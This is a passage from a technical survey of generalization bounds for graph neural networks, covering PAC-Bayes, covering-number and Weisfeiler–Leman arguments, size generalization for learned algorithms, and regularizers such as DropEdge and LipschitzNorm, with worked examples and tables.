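KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

A common posterior adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every trained weight. If the prior is the same Gaussian noise centered at zero, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2s²). With ‖w‖ = 10 and 1,000 training graphs, the bound at 95% probability is 1.58 for s = 0.1, which is vacuous. For s = 1 it is 0.17. More noise improves the bound as long as the noisy networks still classify the training graphs correctly.

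The perturbation lemma, which Neyshabur and colleagues used for ordinary networks in 2017, converts this into a statement about the trained network without noise. Suppose that with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every class score by less than γ/4 on every possible graph. Then the test error exceeds the training margin error by at most a constant times

√((KL + log(N/δ)) / N).

The margin error counts a training graph as wrong unless the correct class leads every other class by more than γ.

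The lemma needs a constant in the weights because it adds noise to the weights while keeping the graph and features fixed. Let L_w be the Lipschitz constant of the scores in the weights. Noise on d weights has a length of about s√d, so s can be about γ/(4·L_w·√d). Then KL is 8·d·L_w²·‖w‖²/γ², and the main term of the bound is proportional to

√d · L_w · ‖w‖ / (γ√N).

This bound has nearly the same form as Tang and Liu's, with ‖w‖ in place of R. Unlike the stability bounds, it does not require the activation function to have a smooth slope, so it applies to ReLU. It also holds for any optimizer and any number of steps.

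### From the maximum degree to the spectral norm

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Urtasun and Zemel, 2020) improves on this calculation by following the noise layer by layer. An h × h noise matrix has length about s·h but spectral norm only about 2s√h. For h = 64, these are 64s and 16s, so each layer tolerates more noise than a calculation based on length allows.

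Consider a GCN for graph classification with l layers, the last of which averages the node vectors and computes the scores. Up to constants and a smaller logarithmic term, the bound on the gap is

√( B² · d^(l−1) · l² · h·log(lh) · Π · S / (γ²N) ).

Here B is an upper bound on the norm of each node's feature vector, d is the largest node degree, counting self-loops, and h is the largest layer width. Π is the product of the squared spectral norms of all weight matrices. S is the sum over layers of ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂², which is small if each matrix acts mainly in a few directions.

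The degree enters the bound because every row of Ã sums to at most √d, so each of the l − 1 aggregations can multiply the effect of the noise at a node by up to √d. For a largest degree of 101 and five aggregations, this contributes a factor of about 102,500. Liao and colleagues also treat message-passing networks with unnormalized sums, where their bound has a better dependence on degree and width than an earlier Rademacher bound by Garg and colleagues. In their tests on real graph datasets, their bound was tighter than the earlier ones.

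For the GCN, the degree factor is avoidable. It comes from treating every node as if it had the largest degree, but the readout averages over nodes, so only the average row sum of Ã^(l−1) matters. This average is at most 1 because Ã has spectral norm 1, so the factor of 102,500 becomes at most 1. On the star with four leaves, the centre's row sum in Ã is 1.465 and each leaf's is 0.816, for an average of 0.946.

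Yang and colleagues note that later work tightened the bounds of Liao and colleagues by linking them to the graph diffusion matrix, which aggregates the features. In 2023, Ju and colleagues replaced the degree with the largest singular value of that matrix. The change also helps networks with plain summation. For example, on a star with 100 leaves, A + I has spectral norm 11, while the largest degree with self-loops is 101. Over five rounds, these give factors of about 161,000 and 10¹⁰. Ju and colleagues report that their bounds are much smaller than earlier ones on real graphs.

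They also construct a case in which the gap is at least of the same order as their upper bound, so a bound that covers all such networks and data cannot avoid the dependence on the spectral norm. A trained network on ordinary data can still have a far smaller gap.

Their proof measures noise stability with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the weights. The noise has mean zero, so its first-order effects on the loss cancel on average. The average increase in loss is about s²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. This describes typical noise around the trained weights, whereas L_w describes the worst direction anywhere. Ju and colleagues found that measurements based on the Hessian tracked the observed gaps of GNNs well.

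*Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work and cites extensions of the PAC-Bayes approach to adversarially altered graphs and to hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes.

### When the nodes are not independent

Liao and colleagues assume that graphs are independent samples, which is reasonable for a collection of molecules. Verma and Zhang assume that the neighbourhoods of different nodes in one graph are independent samples. Their stability argument allows only one training example to change, but in a star graph every neighbourhood contains the centre, so changing the centre's features changes every example. With more layers, the neighbourhoods are larger and overlap more. Yang and colleagues also assume independent samples, but test their theory on the usual transductive benchmarks.

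*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) drops this assumption. It considers a new node that joins the graph after training, and allows the existing nodes to be dependent and to follow different distributions. For a one-layer GCN, the bound adds penalties for three effects:

- dependence among the nodes
- differences between the distributions of the new node and the existing ones
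- differences between the new node's edges and those of a randomly chosen existing node.

The main term contains the Frobenius norm of the normalized adjacency matrix Ã, which the theorem bounds by a constant c_a. No constant bounds this norm for sparse graphs of every size. If every node has degree k, counting self-loops, the squared norm is n/k, where n is the number of nodes, and this growth cancels the 1/n in the bound. With k = 5 and a graph of Cora's size, the main term is at least 7.6 at 95% probability, even if the posterior equals the prior and the features and weights have norm at most 1. Adding nodes of the same degree makes the term slightly larger.

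For two layers, the bound has a further term proportional to the squared Frobenius norm divided by n. The paper states that this term vanishes only if the squared norm grows more slowly than n, and gives the example of a graph with a few hubs connected to almost every node and few other edges. A large star is one such graph. Without self-loops, its normalized adjacency matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of 2 at any size, but its infinity norm grows like √n. The graphs that suit this bound best are therefore among the worst for Tang and Liu's constant L.

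The theorem also assumes that a new node's features and label are independent of its edges. In a citation network, this would mean a paper's topic has no influence on which papers it cites. GNNs work well on such networks largely because neighbours tend to share a topic, so the assumption rules out much of what makes the edges useful.

| Bound | Graph quantity | Depth | Independence assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
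| Verma and Zhang | Largest singular value of the filter, to the power 2T | One layer | Neighbourhoods within one graph |
| Yang and colleagues | Spectral norm of the filter, to the power 2T(K+1) | K hidden layers | Labelled nodes within one graph |
| Liao and colleagues, GCN | Largest degree, to the power (l−1)/2 | l layers | Whole graphs |
| Ju and colleagues | Spectral norm of the diffusion matrix, to the power l−1 | l layers | Whole graphs |
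| Inductive node classification | Frobenius norm of the normalized adjacency matrix | One or two layers | A new node's features and its edges |

Liao and colleagues' bound depends on the width h through √(h·log(lh)), while Yang and colleagues' bound depends on width only through the spectral norms of the weights.

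## Bounds from covering the space of inputs

The bounds in the last two sections depend on how the loss changes with the weights. The constants with respect to the features and the graph give a bound by a different argument. If a network has nearly the same loss on similar graphs, its loss on a training graph is a good estimate of its loss on similar unseen graphs.

### The robustness theorem

Xu and Mannor turned this idea into a theorem in 2012. Suppose the space of labelled graphs splits into K cells, and the loss lies between 0 and M and varies by at most ε within each cell. For N independent training graphs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

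gap ≤ ε + M · √((2K log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / N).

The proof compares how often graphs fall into each cell.

1. Let p_i be the probability that a new graph falls into cell i, and q_i the share of the training graphs in that cell.
2. If q_i equalled p_i for every cell, the training error and the expected error would give each cell the same weight, so they could differ by at most ε.
3. In a random sample the shares differ by chance, which adds at most M times the sum of all |p_i − q_i|.
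4. The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, a standard result on random frequencies, bounds this sum by the square root in the theorem.

The fourth step involves only the cells, so the theorem holds for every network whose loss varies by at most ε within each cell, regardless of how many weights the network has or how it was trained. However, the second term grows with the number of cells, K. With M = 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.12 for 100 cells and 1.18 for 10,000 cells, which makes the bound vacuous in the latter case.

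To apply the theorem to a GNN, one covers the graphs with balls of radius r. Two graphs in the same ball are at most 2r apart, so if the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the graph, it varies by at most 2Lr within a ball. With two classes, each ball needs one cell per label. If B(r) is the covering number, then

gap ≤ 2Lr + M · √((4·B(r)·log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / N).

Smaller balls reduce the first term and increase the second.

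Kawaguchi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the bound can be made to depend mainly on the number of cells that contain training examples. Suppose there are a million cells, but 10,000 training graphs occupy only ten of them. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term of Xu and Mannor's bound is 11.8, while the corresponding part of the newer bound is about 0.35. The improvement disappears if almost every training graph is in a different cell.

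Both results require independent examples. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* adapts the covering approach to nodes and links, which are not independent.

### The cost of a Hölder exponent

Suppose the loss is only Hölder continuous in the graph, with exponent β, and that B(r) grows like r^(−p). For ordinary vectors, p is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, the two terms of the bound are

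r^β and r^(−p/2) / √N.

They are equal when r = N^(−1/(2β+p)), and the gap is then of order

N^(−β/(2β+p)).

| β | p | Order of the bound | Factor by which N must grow to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | N^(−1/4) | 16 |
| 1/2 | 2 | N^(−1/6) | 64 |
| 1 | 10 | N^(−1/12) | 4,096 |
| 1/2 | 10 | N^(−1/22) | about 4.2 million |

The exponent β belongs to the loss as a function of the graph and is unrelated to Tang and Liu's α.

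A Hölder exponent loosens the bound much more here than it does with a cover of the weights. The robustness theorem depends on the number of balls itself, so the exponent changes the power of N, whereas bounds from weight covers depend only on the logarithm of the number of balls, and an exponent of 1/2 roughly doubles that logarithm.

The bound shrinks slowly partly because it uses a single cover. Using a sequence of increasingly fine covers, as in Dudley's integral, improves the order to N^(−β/p) when p exceeds 2β, up to logarithmic factors. For β = 1/2 and p = 2, the order becomes N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/6).

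The bound is weaker for regression than for classification because the labels must be covered too. If the labels fill an interval, p increases by 1. For a Lipschitz loss, an increase in p from 2 to 3 changes the order of the bound from N^(−1/4) to N^(−1/5).

### Covering graphs of every size

For spaces of graphs, the covering number can grow much faster than any power of 1/r. Levie's theorem from 2023 covers all graphs with bounded features in the cut distance, whatever their size. It rests on a regularity lemma, which states that averaging a graph over a suitable division of its nodes into k blocks changes it by at most ε in cut distance. The required k depends on ε but not on the size of the graph. The averaged graph is a k × k grid of edge densities, and after rounding the densities only finitely many grids remain. For sufficiently small ε, the number of balls is at most

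2^(k²), with k about 2^(2/ε²).

The theorem does not specify how small ε must be, so ε = 1/2 serves only as an illustration. With this value, k is 256 and the bound on the number of balls is 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. The true number at this radius can be much smaller. If all features are equal, one ball is enough, because every graphon is within 1/2 of the constant graphon with value 1/2.

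The formula also determines how fast the generalization bound can shrink. The second term is small only if N is larger than 2^(k²), so the smallest usable radius is about 2/√(log₂ log₂ N). Even with 10^100 training graphs, the radius would be 0.69 and the first term about 1.4·L. The bound converges to zero as N grows, but too slowly to be useful for any realistic dataset.

Rauchwerger and Levie improve the second term so that it grows with the square root of the number of balls, instead of in proportion to that number as in Levie's original bound. In the illustration, this lowers the required number of training graphs from about 2^131,072 to 2^65,536. They also allow directed graphs and random labels, whereas Levie assumed the graph determines its label. For fixed depth and dimensions, their Lipschitz constant is at most a polynomial in the constants of the individual layers, so the covering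 number is by far the larger obstacle.

The mover's distance should require fewer balls than the cut distance, but Rauchwerger and colleagues obtain their cover from compactness, which only guarantees that the number of balls is finite. Amran and colleagues proved compactness and equicontinuity for sparse and dense graphs. These properties also imply that the gap tends to zero as N grows, but they give no rate and no bound for a particular N. The result is still an advance for large sparse graphs, which the cut distance hardly distinguishes.

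### Counting graphs with the Weisfeiler–Leman test

A cover is easier to count if all graphs have the same number of nodes. In *Covered Forest*, Vasileiou and colleagues count it with the Weisfeiler–Leman test (1-WL), a method for telling graphs apart by colouring their nodes. Nodes with the same features start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour receive different colours if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour. If the colour counts of two graphs differ after any round, the graphs are different. The test distinguishes the triangle from the three-node path after one round, because the path's end nodes have only one neighbour, but it never distinguishes the hexagon from two triangles.

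Every message-passing network with L layers gives the same output on graphs that have the same colour counts after L rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test. These graphs form a class. If the cells in the robustness theorem are these classes split by label, then ε = 0, and with two labels K is twice the number of classes.

Morris and colleagues found in 2023 that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of these networks, the largest number of graphs they can label in every possible way, equals this same number of classes. Their bound holds only for classification error and requires more training graphs than classes. The robustness theorem also applies to cross-entropy and regression losses. It formally holds for any number of training graphs N, but it is vacuous when there are too many classes.

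The number of classes grows very fast with the number of nodes. The test distinguishes all trees, so the 823,065 trees with 20 nodes each form their own class. Bringing the second term below M for these trees alone would take about 2.3 million training graphs. The test also distinguishes almost all graphs with 20 nodes, so they form close to 6 × 10³⁸ classes.

Merging similar classes reduces this number. Vasileiou and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree that starts from the complete graph, where each step down deletes one edge. A deletion changes the tree distance, measured with the cut norm, by at most 2. They then merge neighbouring classes into groups of at least k + 1, with at most 2k edge changes between any two members. If m is the number of classes, balls of radius 4k give

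B(4k) ≤ m / (k + 1).

Setting k = 3 halves the second term of the bound, but graphs that differ by six edges now share a cell. Increasing k cannot offset the growth of m. Graphs with 20 nodes have at most 190 edges, so even k = 190 would leave more than 10³⁶ cells.

The reduction can be larger for more restricted families of graphs. For binary trees where every node has either two children or none, Vasileiou and colleagues find that each increase of 8 in the radius lowers the bound on the number of balls by a factor of about 6.2, for large enough trees. They also construct a family of graphs from paths in which balls of radius 4 reduce the number of classes by a factor of n/2, where n is the graph size.

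Mean aggregation requires a different test, which records only the proportions of the neighbours' colours. This test gives the same new colour to a centre whose neighbours have colours 1 and 2 and to one whose neighbours have colours 1, 1, 2 and 2. The distance should then also be the one for mean aggregation.

For graphs without node features, the bound relies on equicontinuity in the tree distance. Its first term contains a function that the theorem proves exists, but nobody has computed the function's values, so the bound cannot be evaluated numerically. For graphs with node labels, Vasileiou and colleagues use the forest distance, in which sum-aggregation networks have an explicit Lipschitz constant. To merge classes in this distance, they assume a maximum degree, because otherwise changing one edge could have an unlimited effect.

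### How close the bounds come to measured gaps

Vasileiou and colleagues compared the forest-distance bound with the generalization gaps of three-layer GINs on four molecular datasets, training on 80% of the graphs and averaging the losses over five random seeds. The table gives the figures from their December 2024 preprint and the number of classes in each dataset after three rounds of the test. The last column gives the value of their formula at radius zero, using their own coefficients, at 95% probability.

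| Dataset | Training graphs | Classes | Measured gap | Reported bound, best radius | Reported bound, radius zero | Formula, radius zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 150 | 139 | 0.344 ± 0.095 | 0.705 | 0.946 | 9.5 |
| NCI1 | 3,288 | 3,808 | 0.053 ± 0.151 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 4.3 |
| MCF-7H | 22,216 | 25,448 | 0.002 ± 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.89 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 32,902 | 34,433 | 0.007 ± 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 2.9 |

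If the reported bounds were correct, they would be within a factor of four of the measured gaps, far closer than any other bound discussed so far. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that their bound is tight in practice. However, the reported values don't follow from the formula. On MUTAG the largest loss M is 5.89, so at radius zero the bound is

5.89 · √((4 × 139 × log 2 + 2 log 20) / 150) ≈ 9.5,

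ten times the reported value. Dividing by the number of training graphs outside the square root instead of inside would give 0.78, 0.075, 0.006 and 0.016 for the four datasets. These numbers are much closer to the reported ones, so a slip in the calculation is a plausible explanation, though they do not match exactly.

Changing the radius cannot resolve the discrepancy. Every cover has at least one ball, so at 95% probability the second term alone is at least 1.42 on MUTAG, 0.12 on NCI1, 0.010 on MCF-7H and 0.028 on ogbg-molhiv. All four values exceed the bounds reported at the best radius.

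At radius zero, the correctly computed bound is vacuous on every dataset because it exceeds M, as it does whenever there are more than about 0.36 classes per training graph. Kawaguchi and colleagues' refinement would not help at radius zero either, because most molecules in these datasets are the only member of their class.

A second problem with the experiment is that Vasileiou and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from pairs of graphs and randomly initialized networks, while the measured gaps are for trained networks. An estimate from sampled pairs can be too low, and training can increase the true constant.

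The measured gaps are also a weak test. On every dataset except MUTAG, the gap is smaller than its standard deviation. On MUTAG, the training loss is 1.890 and the test loss is 1.546, but assigning equal probability to both classes would give a loss of only 0.69. The network had not learned to predict well-calibrated probabilities, so its gap is little evidence about the gap of a successfully trained network.

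More expressive networks need even more cells. A network that can distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles is not continuous in a distance that treats them as identical, so its cover has to put them in different cells. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues study the trade-off between expressivity and generalization in *Graph Representational Learning* (2025), using bounds that depend on the distance between training and test graphs. They find that a more expressive GNN may generalize worse unless it has more training data or the test graphs are closer to the training graphs.

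### Assumptions about the data

The covers so far include every possible graph, but real data may occupy only a small part of the space. Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie (2025) assume that every graph comes from one of finitely many template graphons. To generate a graph, one picks a template, perturbs it slightly and draws each edge at random with the probability given by the perturbed template. Their bound applies to networks that aggregate by normalized sum or mean, and decreases as the average number of nodes grows.

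The robustness theorem helps explain why larger graphs make the problem easier. Suppose that each node connects to each other node with probability 1/2 and all features are 1. A node's normalized sum is then close to 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for 100 nodes and 0.005 for 10,000 nodes. Large graphs from the same template give nearly the same output, so each template can serve as one cell, and the number of cells no longer depends on how many graphs are possible. With ten templates, one label per template and 1,000 training graphs, the theorem's second term is only 0.14·M at 95% probability. A network can then generalize even if its complexity exceeds the number of training graphs, provided the graphs are large enough.

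This model allows sparse graphs and unweighted edges, while earlier versions assumed dense graphs with weighted edges. The random fluctuation at a node still shrinks only if its number of neighbours grows, and in molecules that number stays small even when the molecule is large.

Guarantees for random samples are much weaker without assuming a few templates. Rauchwerger and Levie prove that sampling k nodes from any graphon gives a graph whose expected cut distance from the graphon is below 15/√(log k), once k is large enough. Applying a network without a readout multiplies this bound by a Lipschitz constant. 15/√(log k) falls below 1 only when k exceeds about 10⁹⁷.

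Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Manifold Perspective on the Statistical Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, assume instead that the nodes are random points on a manifold, a smooth curved space such as the surface of a sphere, and that nearby points are strongly connected. As the number of nodes grows, the graph approximates the manifold better, and a spectral GNN approaches a limiting network on the manifold. Two graphs sampled from the same manifold therefore give similar results. The bounds apply to both node-level and graph-level prediction and decrease as a power of the number of nodes.

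The dimension of the manifold matters because n random points leave gaps of order (log n / n)^(1/d) in d dimensions. For 10,000 nodes, this is about 0.03 when d = 2 and about 0.5 when d = 10. The bound also increases with the constants that limit how fast the spectral filters vary. Filters that vary slowly generalize better but discriminate less, which is the same trade-off that Gama and colleagues found for changes in edges.

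Both models replace the worst case over all graphs with an assumption about how the data are generated. If new graphs come from a template or manifold absent from the training data, these guarantees do not apply.

### Learning an algorithm from small graphs

If the developer can choose the training examples, covering the inputs gives a stronger result. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* considers networks meant to reproduce an algorithm, such as a shortest-path algorithm, on graphs of any size. The correct output is known for every input, so the training set can consist of the centres of a cover instead of a random sample.

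The central definition is a finite Lipschitz class. This is a family of networks for which some distance between inputs satisfies two conditions: every network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and finitely many balls of any given radius cover all inputs. Let f be the trained network and f* the algorithm, with Lipschitz constants L and L*. Every input x lies within r of some training example x_i, so

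|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ L·r + |f(x_i) − f*(x_i)| + L*·r.

Training minimizes the average of the middle term over the examples, plus a penalty if the network's computable upper bound on L exceeds the bound for the algorithm. If the total is small enough, the network is accurate on every input. The guarantee doesn't depend on a probability distribution, so it also covers graphs much larger than any in the training set.

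The training loss has to be very small, because the average error can be small even when the error on one example is large. With 1,000 examples, the average error must be below 0.00005 to guarantee that no single error exceeds 0.05. The theorem also assumes that networks in the class can approximate the algorithm without their Lipschitz certificates growing too large, and it does not prove that gradient descent will find such a network.

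Networks with mean, maximum, minimum or normalized-sum aggregation form finite Lipschitz classes, but networks with plain summation do not if degrees are unbounded. One layer of summation can compute a node's degree, and complete graphs contain nodes of every degree. If the degree has Lipschitz constant L, nodes of different degrees are at least 1/L apart, so no finite number of balls of radius below 1/L can cover them.

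One of the paper's examples is PageRank, which scores web pages by the links they receive. The paper's version divides by the degree of the receiving node and starts every node at 1. Each node then averages ones, so every value stays at 1 and there is nothing to learn. Standard PageRank instead divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own degree. With an average score of 1 and the usual damping factor of 0.85, the centre of a star with 100 leaves scores about 46, and this score grows without bound as the number of leaves increases. A Lipschitz function is bounded on any space that finitely many balls cover, so the theorem does not apply to standard PageRank on all graphs.

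Shortest paths are a better example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with distance 0 at the source and a large number everywhere else. In each step, every node takes the minimum of its current value and each neighbour's value plus the length of the connecting edge. After K steps, the algorithm has found the shortest paths that use at most K edges. A K-layer network with minimum aggregation can carry out the same calculation. Many dynamic programming problems reduce to shortest paths, including the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. If the number of items is bounded, the theorem covers arbitrarily large weight limits.

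For K steps of Bellman–Ford, the paper constructs a training set of only K + 1 path graphs. If the regularized loss is within ε of its minimum, with ε below 1/2, the network's error on a K-step distance x is at most ε(x + 1) in any graph. With ε = 0.1, the network's estimate of a distance of 9 is off by at most 1. An earlier theorem by Nerem and colleagues needed a penalty that gradient descent cannot optimize directly, while the new one uses a weighted sum of the absolute values of the weights. But the new theorem applies only to networks that have exactly K layers and aggregate a single number per node, and the edge lengths in the training set and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with K.

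Message passing cannot learn some algorithms, however small the loss is. One example is finding a minimum spanning tree, which connects all nodes at the lowest total edge cost. Suppose two graphs each have six nodes and an edge between every pair. The edges of cost 1 form a hexagon in the first graph and two triangles in the second, and all other edges cost 10. In both graphs every node has two edges of cost 1 and three of cost 10, so message passing gives the same output. But the minimum spanning tree costs 5 in the first graph and 14 in the second. Marking the source node removes the corresponding limitation for shortest paths, but spanning trees require a more powerful architecture.

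The experiments trained networks to carry out two or three steps of Bellman–Ford and tested them on random graphs with up to 1,024 nodes. The table compares a standard network with one that can mark a node. Lower scores are better.

| Test graphs | Nodes | Standard network | Network with marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, bounded degree | 64 | 0.9725 | 0.0035 |
| Random, bounded degree | 1,024 | 0.9948 | 0.0030 |
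| Random, unbounded degree | 64 | 0.9725 | 0.0034 |
| Random, unbounded degree | 1,024 | 0.9645 | 0.0038 |
| More varied graphs | 64 | 0.8393 | 0.0032 |
| More varied graphs | 1,024 | 0.8217 | 0.0033 |

With marking, the error hardly changed when the graphs became 16 times larger, as the theory predicts. The standard network also had a much higher training loss, so its failure reflects a lack of expressive power rather than a generalization gap.

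The form of the penalty affected the error but not how the error changed with graph size. On the more varied graphs, the weighted penalty gave an error of 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. An ordinary penalty on absolute values gave 0.0061 and 0.0056. Penalizing squared weights gave 0.034 and 0.037, with standard deviations across the three runs that exceeded the averages. Since the ordinary penalty on absolute values also gave errors that did not grow with the graph, the weighted one does not seem essential for size generalization. Minimum aggregation and the path graphs in the training set are more likely explanations. The tests used at most three steps, so they do not show whether training still succeeds for larger K, where the construction needs exponentially large edge lengths.

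## Lowering the constants in training

Architectures with different Lipschitz constants usually also differ in how closely they fit the training data, so a better test of the theory is to lower one constant in a fixed architecture and measure whether the generalization gap narrows. Many experiments with methods that lower a constant instead measure accuracy on perturbed inputs or on ordinary test data, and neither determines the gap. For example, a method that raises training and test accuracy by five points each leaves the gap unchanged.

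The gap in loss can also be misleading. Dividing the last weight matrix of a GCN by 100 divides the network's constant in the features by 100. The predicted classes don't change, so the accuracy gap stays the same. But with seven classes, every predicted probability moves towards 1/7, so the training and test losses both approach 1.95 and the loss gap nearly disappears.

### What each method limits

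| Method | Quantity it limits | Constant it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Sum of squared weights | In the weights and in the features |
| Spectral normalization | Largest singular value of each weight matrix | In the weights and in the features |
| Orthonormal weights | All singular values of each weight matrix | In the features |
| Jacobian penalty | Slope of the output at the training inputs | In the features, near those inputs only |
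| LipschitzNorm | Size of the attention scores | In the features |
| DropEdge | Number of edges in each training step | In the weights, on the thinned graph |
| Filter regularization | Coefficients or slope of the graph filter | In the weights or in the graph |

Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Tang and Liu recommend it because their constant L contains c_W, the bound on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Their experiments compare architectures and do not test this recommendation. Weight decay can also lower L without changing the generalization gap. For example, if the two weight matrices of a ReLU network have spectral norms 10 and 0.1, dividing the first matrix by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves every output unchanged but lowers c_W from 10 to 1, which lowers L.

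*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes two methods that act directly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty adds these norms to the training loss, while spectral normalization divides each matrix by its largest singular value. In a GCN, Ã also has spectral norm 1, so by the product bound the normalized network's Lipschitz constant in the features is at most 1 at any depth. Spectral normalization was developed for generative adversarial networks, and the evidence that it improved their generated samples does not show how it affects the generalization gap of GNNs.

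*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) supports such methods with a calculation. As the Lipschitz constants of the message and update functions rise from 0 to 10, its generalization bound grows linearly until the constants reach about 1, then almost exponentially. The calculation covers only the bound, and the measured generalization gap may not grow the same way.

All singular values of an orthonormal weight matrix equal 1. If a matrix has singular values 10 and 0.1, spectral normalization turns them into 1 and 0.01, so one direction almost vanishes. Orthonormalization turns both into 1, which better preserves the separation between inputs. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) uses this constraint in GCORN, a variant of the GCN, to improve robustness to attacks on node features, but robustness does not determine the train-test gap. Orthonormality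 also does not minimize every bound, since the robustness bound discussed earlier contains infinity norms, and an orthonormal 64 × 64 matrix can have an infinity norm of up to 8.

A Jacobian penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the output's derivative with respect to the features. It only controls the slope at the training inputs. In node classification on Cora, the whole feature matrix is a single input with nearly 3.9 million entries, so the penalty acts at only one point in the input space. Because the network can still be steep elsewhere, the penalty does not bound its global Lipschitz constant.

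For filters with learned coefficients γ₀, …, γ_K, as in GPR-GNN, a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients has a direct justification. By the degree bound on Ã, which also holds for its powers,

‖g(Ã)‖∞ ≤ (|γ₀| + … + |γ_K|) · √(d_max/d_min).

Halving all the coefficients therefore halves the limit on the filter's norm. However, doubling the last weight matrix would restore the original outputs, so the penalty works best with a limit on the weights. Gama and colleagues' penalty instead limits how steeply the filter varies with the eigenvalues, and in their movie-rating experiment it improved stability without reducing accuracy. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) penalizes a related constant in a generative model that turns noise into node features. The paper bounds this constant using the eigenvalues of the graph matrix, which only have to be computed once because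 the graph is fixed.

### Dropping edges

*DropEdge* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2019) removes a random share of the edges in each training epoch and then renormalizes the adjacency matrix. It uses the full graph for validation and testing. Tang and Liu offer an explanation based on their constant L, which grows with the infinity norm of Ã. Removing edges lowers the maximum degree, which lowers their bound √(d_max/d_min) on that norm.

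But removing edges can also lower the minimum degree. In a triangle, every node has degree 3 with its self-loop, so the bound and the norm are both 1. Deleting one edge leaves a path with degrees 2, 3 and 2. The bound rises to √(3/2) ≈ 1.225, and the norm itself rises to

1/3 + 2/√6 ≈ 1.150.

Tang and Liu's L for a two-layer GCN contains the square of this norm and rises by 32%. The tighter constant derived earlier, which contains ‖Ã²‖∞, rises by 12%. Both rise because the second normalization increases the entries of Ã that remain. Deleting entries without normalizing again could never increase a row sum.

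The argument works better for hubs, although the degree bound does not show this. If a star with 100 leaves loses half of its edges, the norm falls from 7.05 to 4.97, but the bound rises slightly, from 7.11 to 7.14, because the isolated leaves have degree 1.

A more serious problem is that the test uses the full graph. Tang and Liu's theorem compares the training and test losses of one network on one graph, and L for the full graph is the same with or without DropEdge. Dropping edges in training can improve the bound only by reducing how far the weights move from their initial values. The explanation based on L would apply fully only if testing also used the thinned graph.

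Rong and colleagues attribute the benefit to two other effects. Random deletions produce many altered copies of the graph, as random cropping does for images, and they slow over-smoothing, the tendency of repeated aggregation to make node vectors alike. The triangle illustrates the second effect. One aggregation with Ã gives all three nodes the same vector, but if an edge is deleted to leave a path, the aggregation only halves the difference between the two end nodes. The deletion therefore preserves more information, though it also raises the constant.

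They measured clean test accuracy. They tuned the training settings for each network and used the same settings with and without DropEdge, except for the share of dropped edges. The table gives the GCN results in percent.

| Layers | Cora, without | Cora, with | Citeseer, without | Citeseer, with | Pubmed, without | Pubmed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 75.9 | 78.7 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
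| 8 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| 32 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 84.6 | 86.2 |

DropEdge raised accuracy in every case, but not always by narrowing the generalization gap. On Cora, a four-layer GCN without DropEdge reached a low training error and a high validation error, and DropEdge reduced the validation loss, as one would expect from a method that narrows the gap. An eight-layer GCN did not fit even the training data well without DropEdge, so much of the gain at that depth came from easier training. A version that drops different edges in each layer adds more randomness than ordinary DropEdge, yet it had a larger gap because its training loss was lower and its validation loss was similar.

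### Normalized attention scores

Dasoulas and colleagues developed LipschitzNorm, the normalization of attention scores described in the section on node features, mainly to make deep networks trainable. It kept the gradients of the attention weights stable in a 20-layer GAT on Cora, where they otherwise grew to about 10⁸ within 100 epochs.

They measured test accuracy at two depths and compared the method with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

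| Network | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | Pubmed, 15 layers | Pubmed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 38.2 | 29.5 | 68.9 | 28.2 |
| GAT with residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| GAT with LipschitzNorm | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| GAT with both | 80.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 68.7 |

Stable gradients during training explain the results better than a lower Lipschitz constant does. Residual connections alone give most of the improvement, and they do not lower the upper bound on a layer's constant. If a layer has constant L, the sum of its input and output can have a constant of up to L + 1. The constant of the whole network is also unlikely to explain the success of LipschitzNorm, because a bound of 5.5 per layer gives a product of about 10²² over 30 layers, far too large for a useful guarantee.

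The advantage nearly disappears when each method uses its best depth. With all features available, GAT reached 82.3% accuracy on Cora with two layers, and GAT with LipschitzNorm reached 83.1% with five. On Citeseer, they reached 69.3% and 69.1%. LipschitzNorm helped much more when Dasoulas and colleagues removed the features of all unlabelled nodes, so that information had to travel further. It then raised the best accuracy on Cora from 65.3%, with four layers, to 75.3%, with eleven. These experiments did not measure the train-test gap or accuracy under attack.

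### The adversarial generalization gap

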